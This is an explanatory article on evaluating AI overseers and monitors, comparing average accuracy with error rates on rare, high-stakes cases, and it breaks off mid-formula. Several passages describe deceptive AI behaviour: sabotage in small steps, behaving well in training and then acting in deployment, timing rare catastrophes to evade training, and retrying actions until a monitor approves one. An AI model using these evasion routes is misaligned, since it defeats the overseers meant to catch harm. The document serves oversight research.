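# Average accuracy versus tail error rates as standards for AI oversight

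## What an overseer's error rates measure

An AI overseer is a person, a model or a procedure that combines the two to judge the outputs or actions of an AI system. A software engineer who reads an agent's proposed command before letting it run is an overseer, and so is a language model that does the same job. Overseers make mistakes, so anyone who plans to rely on one should first run it on a set of cases, compare its verdicts with the correct ones, and decide whether the result is good enough. "Good enough" can mean that the overseer is right most of the time, or that it rarely errs on the hardest and most consequential cases. The same overseer often meets one of these standards and fails the other, because different error rates count different mistakes.

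### What an overseer does

An overseer's simplest job is to approve or block an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such an overseer for Claude Code, a coding agent (a language model that writes code and runs commands on a user's machine). By default, the user approves the agent's commands. In auto mode, a separate model decides on the riskier ones. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, and either allows the latest command or blocks it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This reviewer rules only on actions that reach outside the sandbox, the restricted part of the machine where the agent may work without asking.

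Other overseers pick the better of two answers. Developers use these judges to compare chatbots over thousands of questions, far more than they could pay people to read. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each test item has a query, two candidate answers and a label for the better one, and the judge is right when its pick matches the label.

An overseer can also review a whole transcript and flag it. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 22 language models a task and another model's solution, sometimes with its step-by-step reasoning, and asked whether the solution contained misbehavior, such as insecure code or a trick that satisfies the test without doing the task. OpenAI has deployed a monitor of this kind for long-running agents. It follows the entire session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue.

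### Ground truth and the basic rates

Ground truth is the correct verdict on a case, and the tester scores the overseer against it. It is easy to establish for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but for an agent's action it usually depends on what the user authorised. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The same command would have been acceptable if the user had asked for exactly that, so a tester who labels commands without their context will get some of the labels wrong.

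Average accuracy is the share of all cases in a test distribution on which the overseer's verdict matches ground truth. The test distribution is simply the mix of cases the tester has chosen, such as a week of real traffic or a public benchmark. Two different mistakes lower the average. The miss rate is the share of harmful or wrong cases that the overseer approves; the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it rejects. These rates have separate denominators. An overseer that approves 13 of 100 harmful actions has a miss rate of 13%, whether those 100 sit among a thousand acceptable actions or a million. What connects the two rates to the average is the base rate, the share of harmful or wrong cases among all the cases the overseer sees:

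average accuracy = 1 − (base rate × miss rate) − ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

With a base rate of 1%, the miss rate gets 1% of the weight in this formula and the false-alarm rate gets 99%. Benchmark designers often change these weights on purpose. Yang and colleagues paired each of their 1,505 misbehaving solutions with a benign one for the same task, which fixes the base rate at 50%. This is a sensible way to measure both error rates, but accuracy on such a set does not predict accuracy on traffic where misbehavior is rare. The two error rates are more likely to stay the same, provided that the harmful cases in the test resemble those in real traffic.

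The names of these rates vary, and two terms from medical statistics, "sensitivity" and "specificity", are easy to misread. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it clears, but authors disagree about which cases are positive. Yang and colleagues treat misbehavior as positive, so one minus sensitivity is the miss rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats a correct answer as positive, so one minus sensitivity is the false-alarm rate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by recommending "false-accept" and "false-reject" rates, which are the rates of misses and false alarms.

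Neither rate fits a judge that picks the better of two answers, because every pair contains one right pick and one wrong one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) notes that this design balances the labels, which makes plain accuracy a suitable measure.

For overseers that approve or reject, the two rates also trade off. Most such overseers have something like a threshold, a level of suspicion above which they reject, and lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms. The threshold in use is called the operating point. OpenAI chose one for its code-review agent that lets more bugs through, because it wanted developers to trust the findings the agent reported. Across the 22 monitors in AutoMonitor-Bench, models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (a correlation of −0.54). A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm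 rate at the same operating point.

### Slices, hard cases and high-stakes cases

A slice is a subset of cases that share a stated property, such as being irreversible deletions. *Slice-based Learning* (2019) uses the word for subsets that are critical to an application, and warns that a model with high overall quality can still have unacceptable failure rates on some of them. The tail error rate is the overseer's error rate on the hardest or highest-stakes slices.

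Such slices can be very small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a model to classify 998,481 agent actions, and the model marked only 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Most emails to customers are presumably harmless, so the share of actions that are both irreversible and harmful must be even smaller.

The tail error rate covers cases that are hard or high-stakes, and a case can be one without the other. A case is hard if a competent judge is likely to get it wrong, and high-stakes if a single wrong verdict would do serious harm. JudgeBench, a benchmark of 350 answer pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, has hard cases with almost nothing at stake, since a wrong pick only lowers a benchmark score. Difficulty also depends on the judge. In *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), 21 models scored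 from 64.5% to 96.4% on JudgeBench, where guessing would get about half, so the strongest model correctly judged many pairs that the weakest got wrong.

A command can be high-stakes but easy to judge. One example is a command that deletes rows from a production database that customers depend on, when the user didn't ask for any deletion. Anyone who reads it carefully can tell that it should not run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates such a deletion 7 on a harm scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is overwriting a scratch file and 10 is something like leaking a company's entire source code.

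Overseers can miss easy cases. Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one "clearly dangerous" command among the ordinary permission prompts of a coding session, and only 13.6% of them blocked it. The block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which suggests that testers missed the command more out of habit than because it was hard to judge. A test made up only of hard cases might leave out commands like this one.

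### How slices add up to the average

Suppose that the slices do not overlap and that together they cover every case. Then:

overall accuracy = sum over slices of (slice share × slice accuracy)

An overseer's average accuracy is the sum of its accuracy on each slice multiplied by that slice's share of the cases. This holds because each product equals the slice's correct verdicts divided by the total number of cases. No slice can therefore lower the average by more than its own share. If a slice makes up one case in a thousand, an overseer that gets every case in it wrong loses a tenth of a percentage point of average accuracy.

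The condition that slices must not overlap matters in practice. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) presents Slice Finder, a tool that searches a data set for slices on which a model does badly. These slices may overlap, so a tester who put them into the sum could count some cases twice. The search also favours slices large enough to affect overall quality. That is reasonable for raising the average, but the search would miss a slice of one case in a thousand.

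Suppose a coding agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 9,900 are acceptable, 90 are harmful but reversible, and 10 are harmful and irreversible. The base rate of harm is therefore 1%. We assume these are all the actions there are, so there is no sampling error. Overseer A raises 20 false alarms and misses 5 reversible harms and 8 irreversible ones. Overseer B raises 150 false alarms and misses 9 reversible harms and 1 irreversible one. The last column of the table adds a rule that approves everything.

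| | Overseer A | Overseer B | Approve everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms (of 9,900) | 20 | 150 | 0 |
| Misses, reversible harm (of 90) | 5 | 9 | 90 |
| Misses, irreversible harm (of 10) | 8 | 1 | 10 |
| All errors | 33 | 160 | 100 |
| **Average accuracy** | **99.67%** | **98.40%** | **99.00%** |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20% | 1.52% | 0% |
| Miss rate | 13% | 10% | 100% |
| **Tail error rate (irreversible harm)** | **80%** | **10%** | **100%** |

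Overseer A's average accuracy is 0.99 × 0.9980 + 0.009 × 0.9444 + 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.9967, of which irreversible actions contribute 0.0002. B's is 0.9750 + 0.0081 + 0.0009 = 0.9840. B stops seven more irreversible actions than A, which raises its average by 0.07 of a percentage point, but its 130 additional false alarms lower the average by 1.3 points. The overall miss rates, 13% for A and 10% for B, are not much more informative, because nine in ten of the harmful actions are reversible and A does slightly better on those.

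The approve-everything rule beats B on average accuracy by 0.6 of a point, even though it never stops anything. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the same problem in tornado forecasting. In July 1884, J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley had predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes.

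That November the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a score that is zero for the constant forecast. It is the share of tornadoes that the forecaster predicted, minus the share of tornado-free occasions on which he predicted one. For model judges, Collot and colleagues recommend either the same score, now called Youden's J, or its rescaled form, balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on harmful cases and the accuracy on acceptable ones. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 labelled responses violated a safety policy, so a judge that flagged nothing would have been 91.7% accurate. A judge that caught 76% of the violations had an accuracy of 85%, and one that caught only 57% had an accuracy of 90%. Balanced accuracy ranks the judge that caught more violations higher, at 81% against 75%.

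Balanced accuracy also ranks the coding agent's overseer B above overseer A, but only narrowly, at 94.2% to 93.4%. Approving everything gets 50%, so the measure no longer rewards an overseer for never objecting. Yet less than one point separates an overseer that lets eight of ten irreversible actions through from one that lets one through. Balanced accuracy corrects for the base rate, but it still counts missing a reversible harmful action the same as missing an irreversible one. Only a separate error rate for irreversible actions shows the difference.

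### What each standard is for

Under the average standard, an overseer is acceptable when its average accuracy on a stated test distribution reaches a set level. Average accuracy estimates how often a verdict on a case from that distribution will be right, and it shows which of two judges makes fewer errors overall. A developer needs to know this when thousands of verdicts go into one comparison between chatbots and no single wrong pick has much effect. Li and colleagues call a single accuracy or agreement score the "dominant reporting convention" for model judges. The average holds only for the mix of cases used to measure it. If A and B kept their miss and false-alarm rates while the base rate rose above about 30%, B would have the higher average.

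The tail standard accepts an overseer when its error rate on named slices stays below a set limit. It is for uses in which later successes do not make up for one failure, such as approving a command that permanently deletes a database. A rule that blocks everything meets this standard because it misses none of the ten irreversible actions, even though its average accuracy is 1%. A limit on tail errors therefore needs a limit on false alarms beside it, just as a high average needs a comparison with the rule that approves everything. Overseer A does better on the 10,000 actions by the average standard and B does better by the tail standard, so the choice between them depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with an irreversible loss.

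## Deciding whether average error is the right standard

One way to choose between overseers A and B is to weight each kind of mistake by how bad it is. Suppose a false alarm has a weight of 1, perhaps representing the minute a developer spends overriding a wrong refusal, and a missed reversible harm has a weight of 20. The weight of a missed irreversible harm is harder to set, so call it c. Over the 10,000 actions, A's mistakes total 20 + (5 × 20) + 8c = 120 + 8c, and B's total 150 + (9 × 20) + c = 330 + c. The totals are equal at c = 30, and B's is lower for any larger c.

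Average accuracy counts every mistake as 1 unit, so A has the lower total, 33 to 160. But 30 units is a low weight for an irreversible loss. If a unit is a minute of a developer's time, 30 units is half an hour, and rebuilding a deleted production database could easily take days. The crossover also does not depend much on the weight of a reversible miss. If that weight were 100 instead of 20, B would have the lower total starting at a c of about 76.

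If c is very high, neither overseer is good enough. Blocking all 10,000 actions loses 9,900 units to false alarms, which is less than B's total loss once c exceeds 9,570. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports a similar result for systems that keep generating code until some of it passes a set of tests. Some code passes despite subtle bugs, and if a bug does enough harm compared with the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts is zero.

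These totals are still averages, although they weight some mistakes more than others. Using them assumes that the assessor can estimate c and that fewer false alarms can make up for a lost database. Both assumptions are reasonable for many deployments, but an assessor should be able to explain why they hold for the one being assessed.

### The low-stakes setting

*Low stakes alignment* (Paul Christiano, 2021) describes conditions under which only an AI system's average behaviour matters. It defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, and care only about its behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

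The main benefit is that drift becomes tolerable. An AI system may behave badly for a while when it receives inputs unlike its training data. In a low-stakes setting, its mistakes during that time do little harm, and the developer can train it on the new inputs as they arrive instead of having to foresee the difficult cases.

Christiano states the goal as a bound on how far the AI's total utility can fall short of an aligned system's. Suppose the AI makes T decisions. Let U[t](y) be the expected utility if the AI gives output y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. Let ρ (rho) be the largest difference that any single output can make to this utility. The latency, k, is the number of steps before the AI can learn from a decision, so the developer has time to train on everything up to step t before the decision at step t + k. The goal is to keep the total shortfall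 within O(ρk√T), meaning at most a constant multiple of ρk√T.

If ρ = 1 and k = 10, and we ignore the constant, the permitted shortfall after 10,000 decisions is 10 × 100 = 1,000, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision, so a long deployment gets closer and closer to aligned behaviour on average. But the bound is informative only if ρk, the damage the AI can do before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision could destroy everything, ρ would be as large as the total, and the bound would allow the loss of everything at stake.

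Deriving the bound starts with splitting the shortfall into separate decisions. Because U[t] assumes aligned behaviour after step t, the value of the AI's actual output at one step equals the value of the aligned output at the next. The intermediate terms therefore cancel, and the shortfall is the sum, over all steps, of U[t](aligned output) − U[t](actual output). Training can reduce each of these differences. For stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model in small increments, known theorems limit such a sum to the order of √T.

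Those theorems require convex losses, which roughly means that the error surface is a single bowl, so stepping downhill leads to the lowest point. Neural networks don't have such a surface. Christiano replies that whatever stops training from finding the best model holds back aligned and unaligned models alike, so the right comparison is with the best model that training can find. He offers this as a heuristic, and it is plausible, but it doesn't prove the bound for the systems people use.

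The bound also requires a perfect objective. Christiano assumes that developers can compute U exactly, but grants that they cannot, since feedback on some decisions takes years. In practice they train on an overseer's verdicts, some of which are wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the bound with an extra term, O(ρk√T + ρε′T), where ε′ is the share of cases that the system may still get wrong after training. The extra term grows in proportion to T. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, the two terms are equal at a million decisions, and after that the extra one is larger. Retraining against the same flawed verdicts does not shrink it. An average standard therefore has to limit the error rate itself, even where the stakes are low.

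### A safety case that depends on low stakes

In a safety case, a developer argues from evidence that a system will be safe in its intended setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The developer trains the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a human judge or a model simulating one picks the winner, and the winner earns the reward. Ideally, neither debater can earn more by being dishonest.

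The argument consists of four claims: training has taught the systems to play the debate game well; systems that play it well make few mistakes; continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below some limit ε; and at that error rate the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. The last claim is more about the deployment than the agent. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and then sends back something like a research paper. Staff reset the datacentre before the next run.

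Sabotage would take some minimum number of bad actions, which Buhl and colleagues call Z, and the developer has to show that the agent cannot commit that many in one run. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as though a hostile and competent system had chosen it.

The chance of sabotage can vary widely at the same average error rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a run consists of 200 actions and that the agent errs in 1% of them on average. If errors were independent, the chance of sabotage per run would be 87% if it took one bad action and about 1 in 25,000 if it took ten. But errors may cluster, because one wrong assumption can affect every action that depends on it. If they came in blocks of ten consecutive actions, with 1% of blocks bad, the chance of at least ten errors would be 18%. Besides the average error rate, the assessor therefore needs to know how errors cluster and how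 many bad actions sabotage takes (Z).

Buhl and colleagues add a stricter check for the finished paper, the only output that leaves the datacentre in normal use. The company runs several further debates on the paper and uses it only if every debate concludes that it is true. So although Buhl and colleagues accept occasional errors in the agent's work, they do not rely on average accuracy for the most consequential output.

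They do not think the argument is strong with today's techniques, and they expect the low-stakes claim to fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. If one action can do unacceptable damage, the fourth claim is false by definition. The third is also doubtful, because retraining comes too late if a system behaves well in training and waits for an opportunity in deployment. One suggestion is to judge candidate actions and train on them before the agent carries any out.

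*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally because they tend to justify a system after its developers have built it. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch does better in one respect, since its first step is to choose a deployment in which errors can do little harm.

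Christiano warns that a deployment can be dangerous even if every decision in it is low-stakes. In a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days, an AI could still do great harm "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". Buhl and colleagues name a similar weakness in their own argument. An agent might write papers that are never false but always slightly misleading, and resetting the datacentre only partly prevents this. An overseer could approve every such step and still have a low measured error rate if the people labelling the test cases did not understand the steps either.

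### Losses that do not average out

The case for the tail standard begins with losses that are large, rare and hard to offset. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives an example from self-driving cars. A developer trains two models to predict what human drivers would do. On a wide road, drivers vary harmlessly in how far left or right they keep, and model A predicts that variation slightly better than model B. But when there is a hazard in the road, A predicts that a driver is as likely to hit it as to go round it. Hazards are so rare that this error hardly affects A's average score, so A can score better than B overall despite being far more dangerous to ride in.

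They propose giving each requirement its own test cases and its own limit on acceptable error. Doing better than the limit on ordinary roads gives a model no extra credit, so it cannot make up for failing on hazards. The weight on hazards also no longer depends on how often they occur. Raising c in the cost comparison would not rule out such trade-offs as separate limits do, because however high c is, an overseer can still offset another lost database by avoiding enough false alarms.

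Whether average error should be ruled out as a standard depends on the kind of loss. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is undesirable but not catastrophic by this definition, and most irreversible mistakes by a coding agent aren't catastrophic either. If a company loses data of known value, it can price the loss, and a weighted average may serve it well. Pricing makes no sense for an outcome that must never happen, and it is hard to price a loss that would put the company out of business, because there would be no later successes to offset it.

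The Center mainly argues that ordinary training fails to control such events. Developers train systems for average performance, which very rare behaviour barely affects, and the behaviour may never appear during training. If a system does something catastrophic once in a million actions, the chance of seeing it in 100,000 training cases is about 10%, but it is almost certain to happen over ten million actions in deployment. A deceptive system might choose a rate like this because it is low enough to get through training and high enough to act eventually. Searching for bad inputs fails if they are too rare to find, so the Center works on ways to estimate catastrophic rates without finding an example.

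*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) takes the strictest view. A 99.9% success rate is excellent in most of AI, but in alignment the remaining 0.1% could include an existential catastrophe, so researchers should scrutinize every safety claim as though it were false. Navaie compares this with commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but says the comparison gives no target for AI because AI lacks aviation's failure statistics and well-defined failure modes. Applying the strict view to every overseer would also be wasteful, since a wrong pick between two chatbot answers harms almost nobody. Navaie's more useful principle is that the evidence for a safety claim should grow with the severity and irreversibility of the failures it is meant to rule out. A reviewer of database deletions would therefore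 need much stronger evidence than a judge of chatbot answers, who needs little more than a good average.

False alarms can also do serious harm. The Alignment Research Center notes that blocking an output may be catastrophic in an emergency if there is no safe fallback. The comparison of A and B counts a false alarm as a loss of 1 unit, which is reasonable for a coding agent whose user can simply approve the command but too low for an agent that runs a hospital's power supply.

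### Selection against the overseer

An average error rate describes outputs that haven't been selected based on the overseer's verdicts, but developers often select outputs that way. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N answers and the developer keeps the one the overseer scores highest. If 0.1% of all outputs are wrong but get the top score, the chance that at least one of them appears among 1,000 samples is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

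If correct outputs never get top marks, the developer ends up with a wrong answer whenever a wrong one does. If another 0.1% of outputs are correct and also get top marks, about half of the top-scoring outputs are wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the general case: as N grows, the chance that the top-scoring answer is correct approaches the share of correct answers in the highest score band. In that limit, the overseer's accuracy on all other outputs doesn't matter.

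Iyengar also treats overseers that only accept or reject. Let a be the probability that an answer is correct and the overseer accepts it, and let s be the probability that the overseer accepts an answer, correct or not. If the system submits one of the N answers' accepted candidates at random, and answers to the same task are independent, then

probability of submitting a correct answer = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

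More samples bring the second factor close to 1, so success cannot exceed a/s. For an overseer with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, on a task where the model is right 10% of the time, a = 0.09, s = 0.135, and the ceiling is 67%. On a harder task, where the model is right 1% of the time, the ceiling falls to 15%. The overseer's average accuracy is about 95% on both tasks.

Real overseers show the same weakness on hard problems. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to check a sample of mathematics solutions that an automatic verifier had approved. The experts found that 28% of the approvals were wrong when two attempts had been enough to get an approved solution, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. Easy problems yield a correct answer early, so the longer a search continues, the more likely it is that an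 approval is a mistake. Two language models judged the same solutions and marked 24% and 13% of the hardest group as wrong, so an audit by either model would have found only about half or a quarter of the errors.

Adding more overseers helps less the more their failures overlap. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed on the same ones. Model judges' failures partly overlap. Iyengar reports that on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, a third of wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Majority votes among judges lowered the attainable success rate on MATH-500, though not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

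Selection can also happen without best-of-N sampling, as when an agent tries different versions of a command until the overseer approves one. Overseer B misses 10% of irreversible harms, so if its verdicts on different versions were independent, at least one of ten harmful attempts would get through 65% of the time. A deceptive system could search for such a version deliberately. The Alignment Research Center considers using a weaker, trusted model to detect catastrophic actions by a stronger one. If the weaker model has even a small chance of recognising each such action, its verdicts still provide some information about the risk. But if there are actions it can never recognise, and the stronger model knows which, the measured rate of catastrophic actions can be zero even when there is a real danger.

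### What closer scrutiny costs

An overseer's error rates depend partly on how much time and money go into each verdict. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) describes a problem in which people could understand any one of an AI's actions given enough time, but the AI takes too many actions for that. Shlegeris argues that this is more common than the problem people too often picture, in which no human could ever understand the actions. Better methods lower the cost of a given quality of oversight, but a developer still has to set a budget per action, which determines how subtle a harmful action can be before the overseer misses it.

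The budget can differ between actions. Anthropic classed 0.8% of agent actions as apparently irreversible, or 80 in 10,000. At ten minutes each, a person could review those 80 in about 13 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 would take nearly 1,700. A strict standard may therefore be practical for irreversible actions even when it isn't for all actions, provided that the irreversible ones can be identified reliably and with little effort. Human attention does not always go to the hardest work at present. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that produced them sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

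Shlegeris also separates throughput, the number of verdicts a budget allows, from latency, the time each verdict takes. If an agent needs approval before acting, slow verdicts keep it waiting. If it acts before the verdict arrives, slow verdicts delay the retraining that the low-stakes argument depends on.

### Questions to ask about a deployment

An assessor can work out whether average error is the right standard for a deployment by finding ρ and k in practice. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to decide on refunds of up to $50, and a model oversees the agent. The agent handles 2,000 requests a day. Staff audit the decisions every evening and correct the overseer before morning.

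Reversibility comes first because it determines how much one wrong verdict can cost. The shop may never recover a refund, but it loses at most $50 on each one, so ρ is $50. Volume and correction time together determine k. With 2,000 decisions between corrections, the shop would lose at most $100,000 in a day, even if every verdict were wrong. If it could absorb that loss, average accuracy is a sensible standard for its overseer.

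Correction time has to include the time it takes to notice a problem. If wrong refunds showed up only in the monthly accounts, the worst case would be about $3 million. For coding agents, the time between human checks has been growing. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

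How quickly an error causes damage also matters. An evening audit is soon enough to catch a mistaken refund, but a leaked password can cause harm within minutes. High volume also makes rare failures recur. At 2,000 decisions a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about once every 500 days.

The assessor should then ask who gains from the overseer's mistakes. If customers share the wording that gets a refund approved, more requests will use it, and last month's accuracy will no longer apply to this month's verdicts. The $100,000 limit would still hold, because it does not depend on the overseer being right.

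The same agent might also delete customer accounts. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days, it can reverse a wrong deletion as long as someone notices within that time, and average error may still be an adequate standard. Without backups, a deletion is permanent and the harm may have no obvious upper bound. The shop could still judge the refund verdicts by their average error, but it would need a separate limit on how often the overseer approves a wrong deletion.

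## Checking whether a good average conceals concentrated failures

The shop can judge its refund verdicts by average error only if the overseer's mistakes are not concentrated in the larger refunds. Suppose that 90% of requests are for $10 and 10% are for $50, and that a mistake costs the amount requested. An overseer that errs on 2% of each kind costs the shop 2% × $14 = $0.28 per request. Another overseer errs on 1% of the small requests and 11% of the large ones. Its average error is also 2%, but it costs the shop $0.09 on small requests and $0.55 on large ones, or $0.64 per request.

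In general,

expected cost per case = average error rate × average cost of an error + covariance

The covariance is positive when the overseer errs more often in slices where errors cost more. It is zero for the first overseer and $0.36 for the second. It is zero whenever every slice has the same error rate or every error costs the same. If both are true, the average is not misleading, because equal error rates keep it the same when the mix of cases changes, and equal costs mean it doesn't matter where the errors fall. A judge that compares chatbot answers may come close to meeting these conditions, at least the one on costs. But a good average is not evidence that errors are spread evenly, and several common practices make an uneven spread hard to see.

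### Subgroups without labels

A tester can compute error rates only for slices that are labelled separately. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used the term "hidden stratification" for the problem that arises when labels are too coarse. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan. If a classifier does badly on an uncommon kind, a tester who sees only the overall score won't notice, because the common kinds dominate it. In medicine the uncommon kinds are often the dangerous ones, since serious disease is usually rarer than mild disease.

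One example is a classifier that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray, and 80% of the test images with a collapsed lung also showed a drain. Its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.87 overall. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so a perfect classifier has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so it apparently relied on the tube. Patients with a drain are already being treated, so the classifier did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

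The researchers found this by error auditing, in which an expert looks through a model's mistakes for a pattern. A radiologist noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. Auditing doesn't require a list of subgroups, but it depends on what the expert notices, and a rare subgroup may produce too few mistakes to form a pattern.

In schema completion, an expert lists the subgroups beforehand and labels the test set with them. A hip-fracture model that detected 98.1% of 643 fractures detected only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, so it missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures overall. Schema completion is slow, and it covers only the subgroups the expert thought of.

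An algorithm can also search for subgroups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used k-means clustering, which sorts cases into groups of similar ones, and compared the groups' error rates. This worked well for collapsed lungs, where 84% of the images in the low-error group had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error group. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the clusters did not separate subgroups the researchers already knew about. The researchers also ignored clusters of 100 images or fewer, so this search could not have isolated the 38 subtle fractures. Across their experiments, performance differed by up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

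Later searches have found larger gaps. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) grouped images by their appearance and by the classifier's predictions, without using the correct labels. On chest X-rays they found subgroups with accuracy below 60%, while most had around 90%. Splitting patients by recorded attributes such as age and sex did not reveal such weak groups. To test the method, they trained classifiers on X-rays with artificial marks that gave misleading clues to the diagnosis, and the method recovered the groups that the marks affected. The method can't be tested this way on real data, because nobody knows the true subgroups.

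The classifier was only 5% accurate on one subgroup of skin lesions. The subgroup contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. These lesions may not share a feature that the classifier handles badly. Because the grouping uses the classifier's predictions, it can simply gather the lesions that the classifier calls malignant, and where malignancy is rare, most of those will be benign whatever they look like. A tester who finds a subgroup with a high error rate this way should work out what its cases have in common, collect new cases with that property, and measure the error rate on them.

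Working out what the cases in a high-error subgroup have in common can be difficult. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Metadata* that the subgroups found by searching for concentrated errors may mean little to a clinician. Their method predicts named properties from each image, such as its quality or the patient's age band, and reports errors by property. It still needs a small set of images with the true values of those properties to correct the predictions.

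Overseers that read text are easier to check in this way because a tester can edit the cases. Suppose a monitor catches insecure code mainly when the code contains a comment describing the shortcut. The comment then plays the same role as the chest drain. A tester could delete the comments and run the monitor again to see how much it depends on them.

### Scores without a threshold

AUROC can mislead even without hidden subgroups. It averages over every pairing of a bad case with a good one, but a deployed overseer uses a single threshold, often a strict one.

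Two hypothetical monitors each have an AUROC of 0.92. The first scores every harmful action above exactly 92% of the acceptable ones. The second scores 84% of harmful actions above all acceptable ones, and the other 16% above only half of them, which gives 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92. With the false-alarm rate capped at 5%, the second monitor catches at least 84% of harmful actions, while the first catches none. This is because 8% of acceptable actions score higher on the first monitor than any harmful one, so a threshold low enough to flag a harmful action would also flag that 8%.

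*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a real monitor similar to the first one. Gao tested activation monitors, which read the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 on AgentDojo, a benchmark where an attacker plants instructions in the output of an agent's tools. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent had carried out the attacker's goal. The sample is small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance.

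Part of the explanation is that the AUROC was for single attempts, while the 5% limit applied to a whole test case of up to ten attempts at the same task. If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of ten safe attempts, and these chances are independent, it raises at least one false alarm 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% of the time. Keeping the false alarm rate for whole cases below 5% therefore requires a much stricter threshold. Thresholds may also not carry over to new cases. Two other monitors had thresholds meant to produce a 10% false alarm rate, but they raised false alarms in 19% and 20% of the safe cases.

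Another of Gao's monitors combined activations with the words of the input to pick out high-stakes requests. Its AUROC was 0.957, but it detected only 64.2% of these requests when false alarms were limited to 5%, and 74.2% when they were limited to 10%. The detection rates were low partly because Gao had only 69 ordinary inputs for setting the threshold and wanted 95% confidence that false alarms would stay within the limit, which required a cautious threshold. The actual false-alarm rate at the 5% setting was 0.66%. With more data, Gao could probably have lowered the threshold and detected more high-stakes requests.

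Choosing between monitors by AUROC can even favour the worse one. Gao retrained a refusal-predicting monitor with a focus on low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, yet with a 10% budget it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, and raised fewer false alarms. A version aimed at a 5% budget detected fewer refusals than the original monitor, so this training does not reliably improve monitors.

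AUROC also does not depend on the base rate, although the usefulness of an alert does. The share of alerts that are correct is called precision:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

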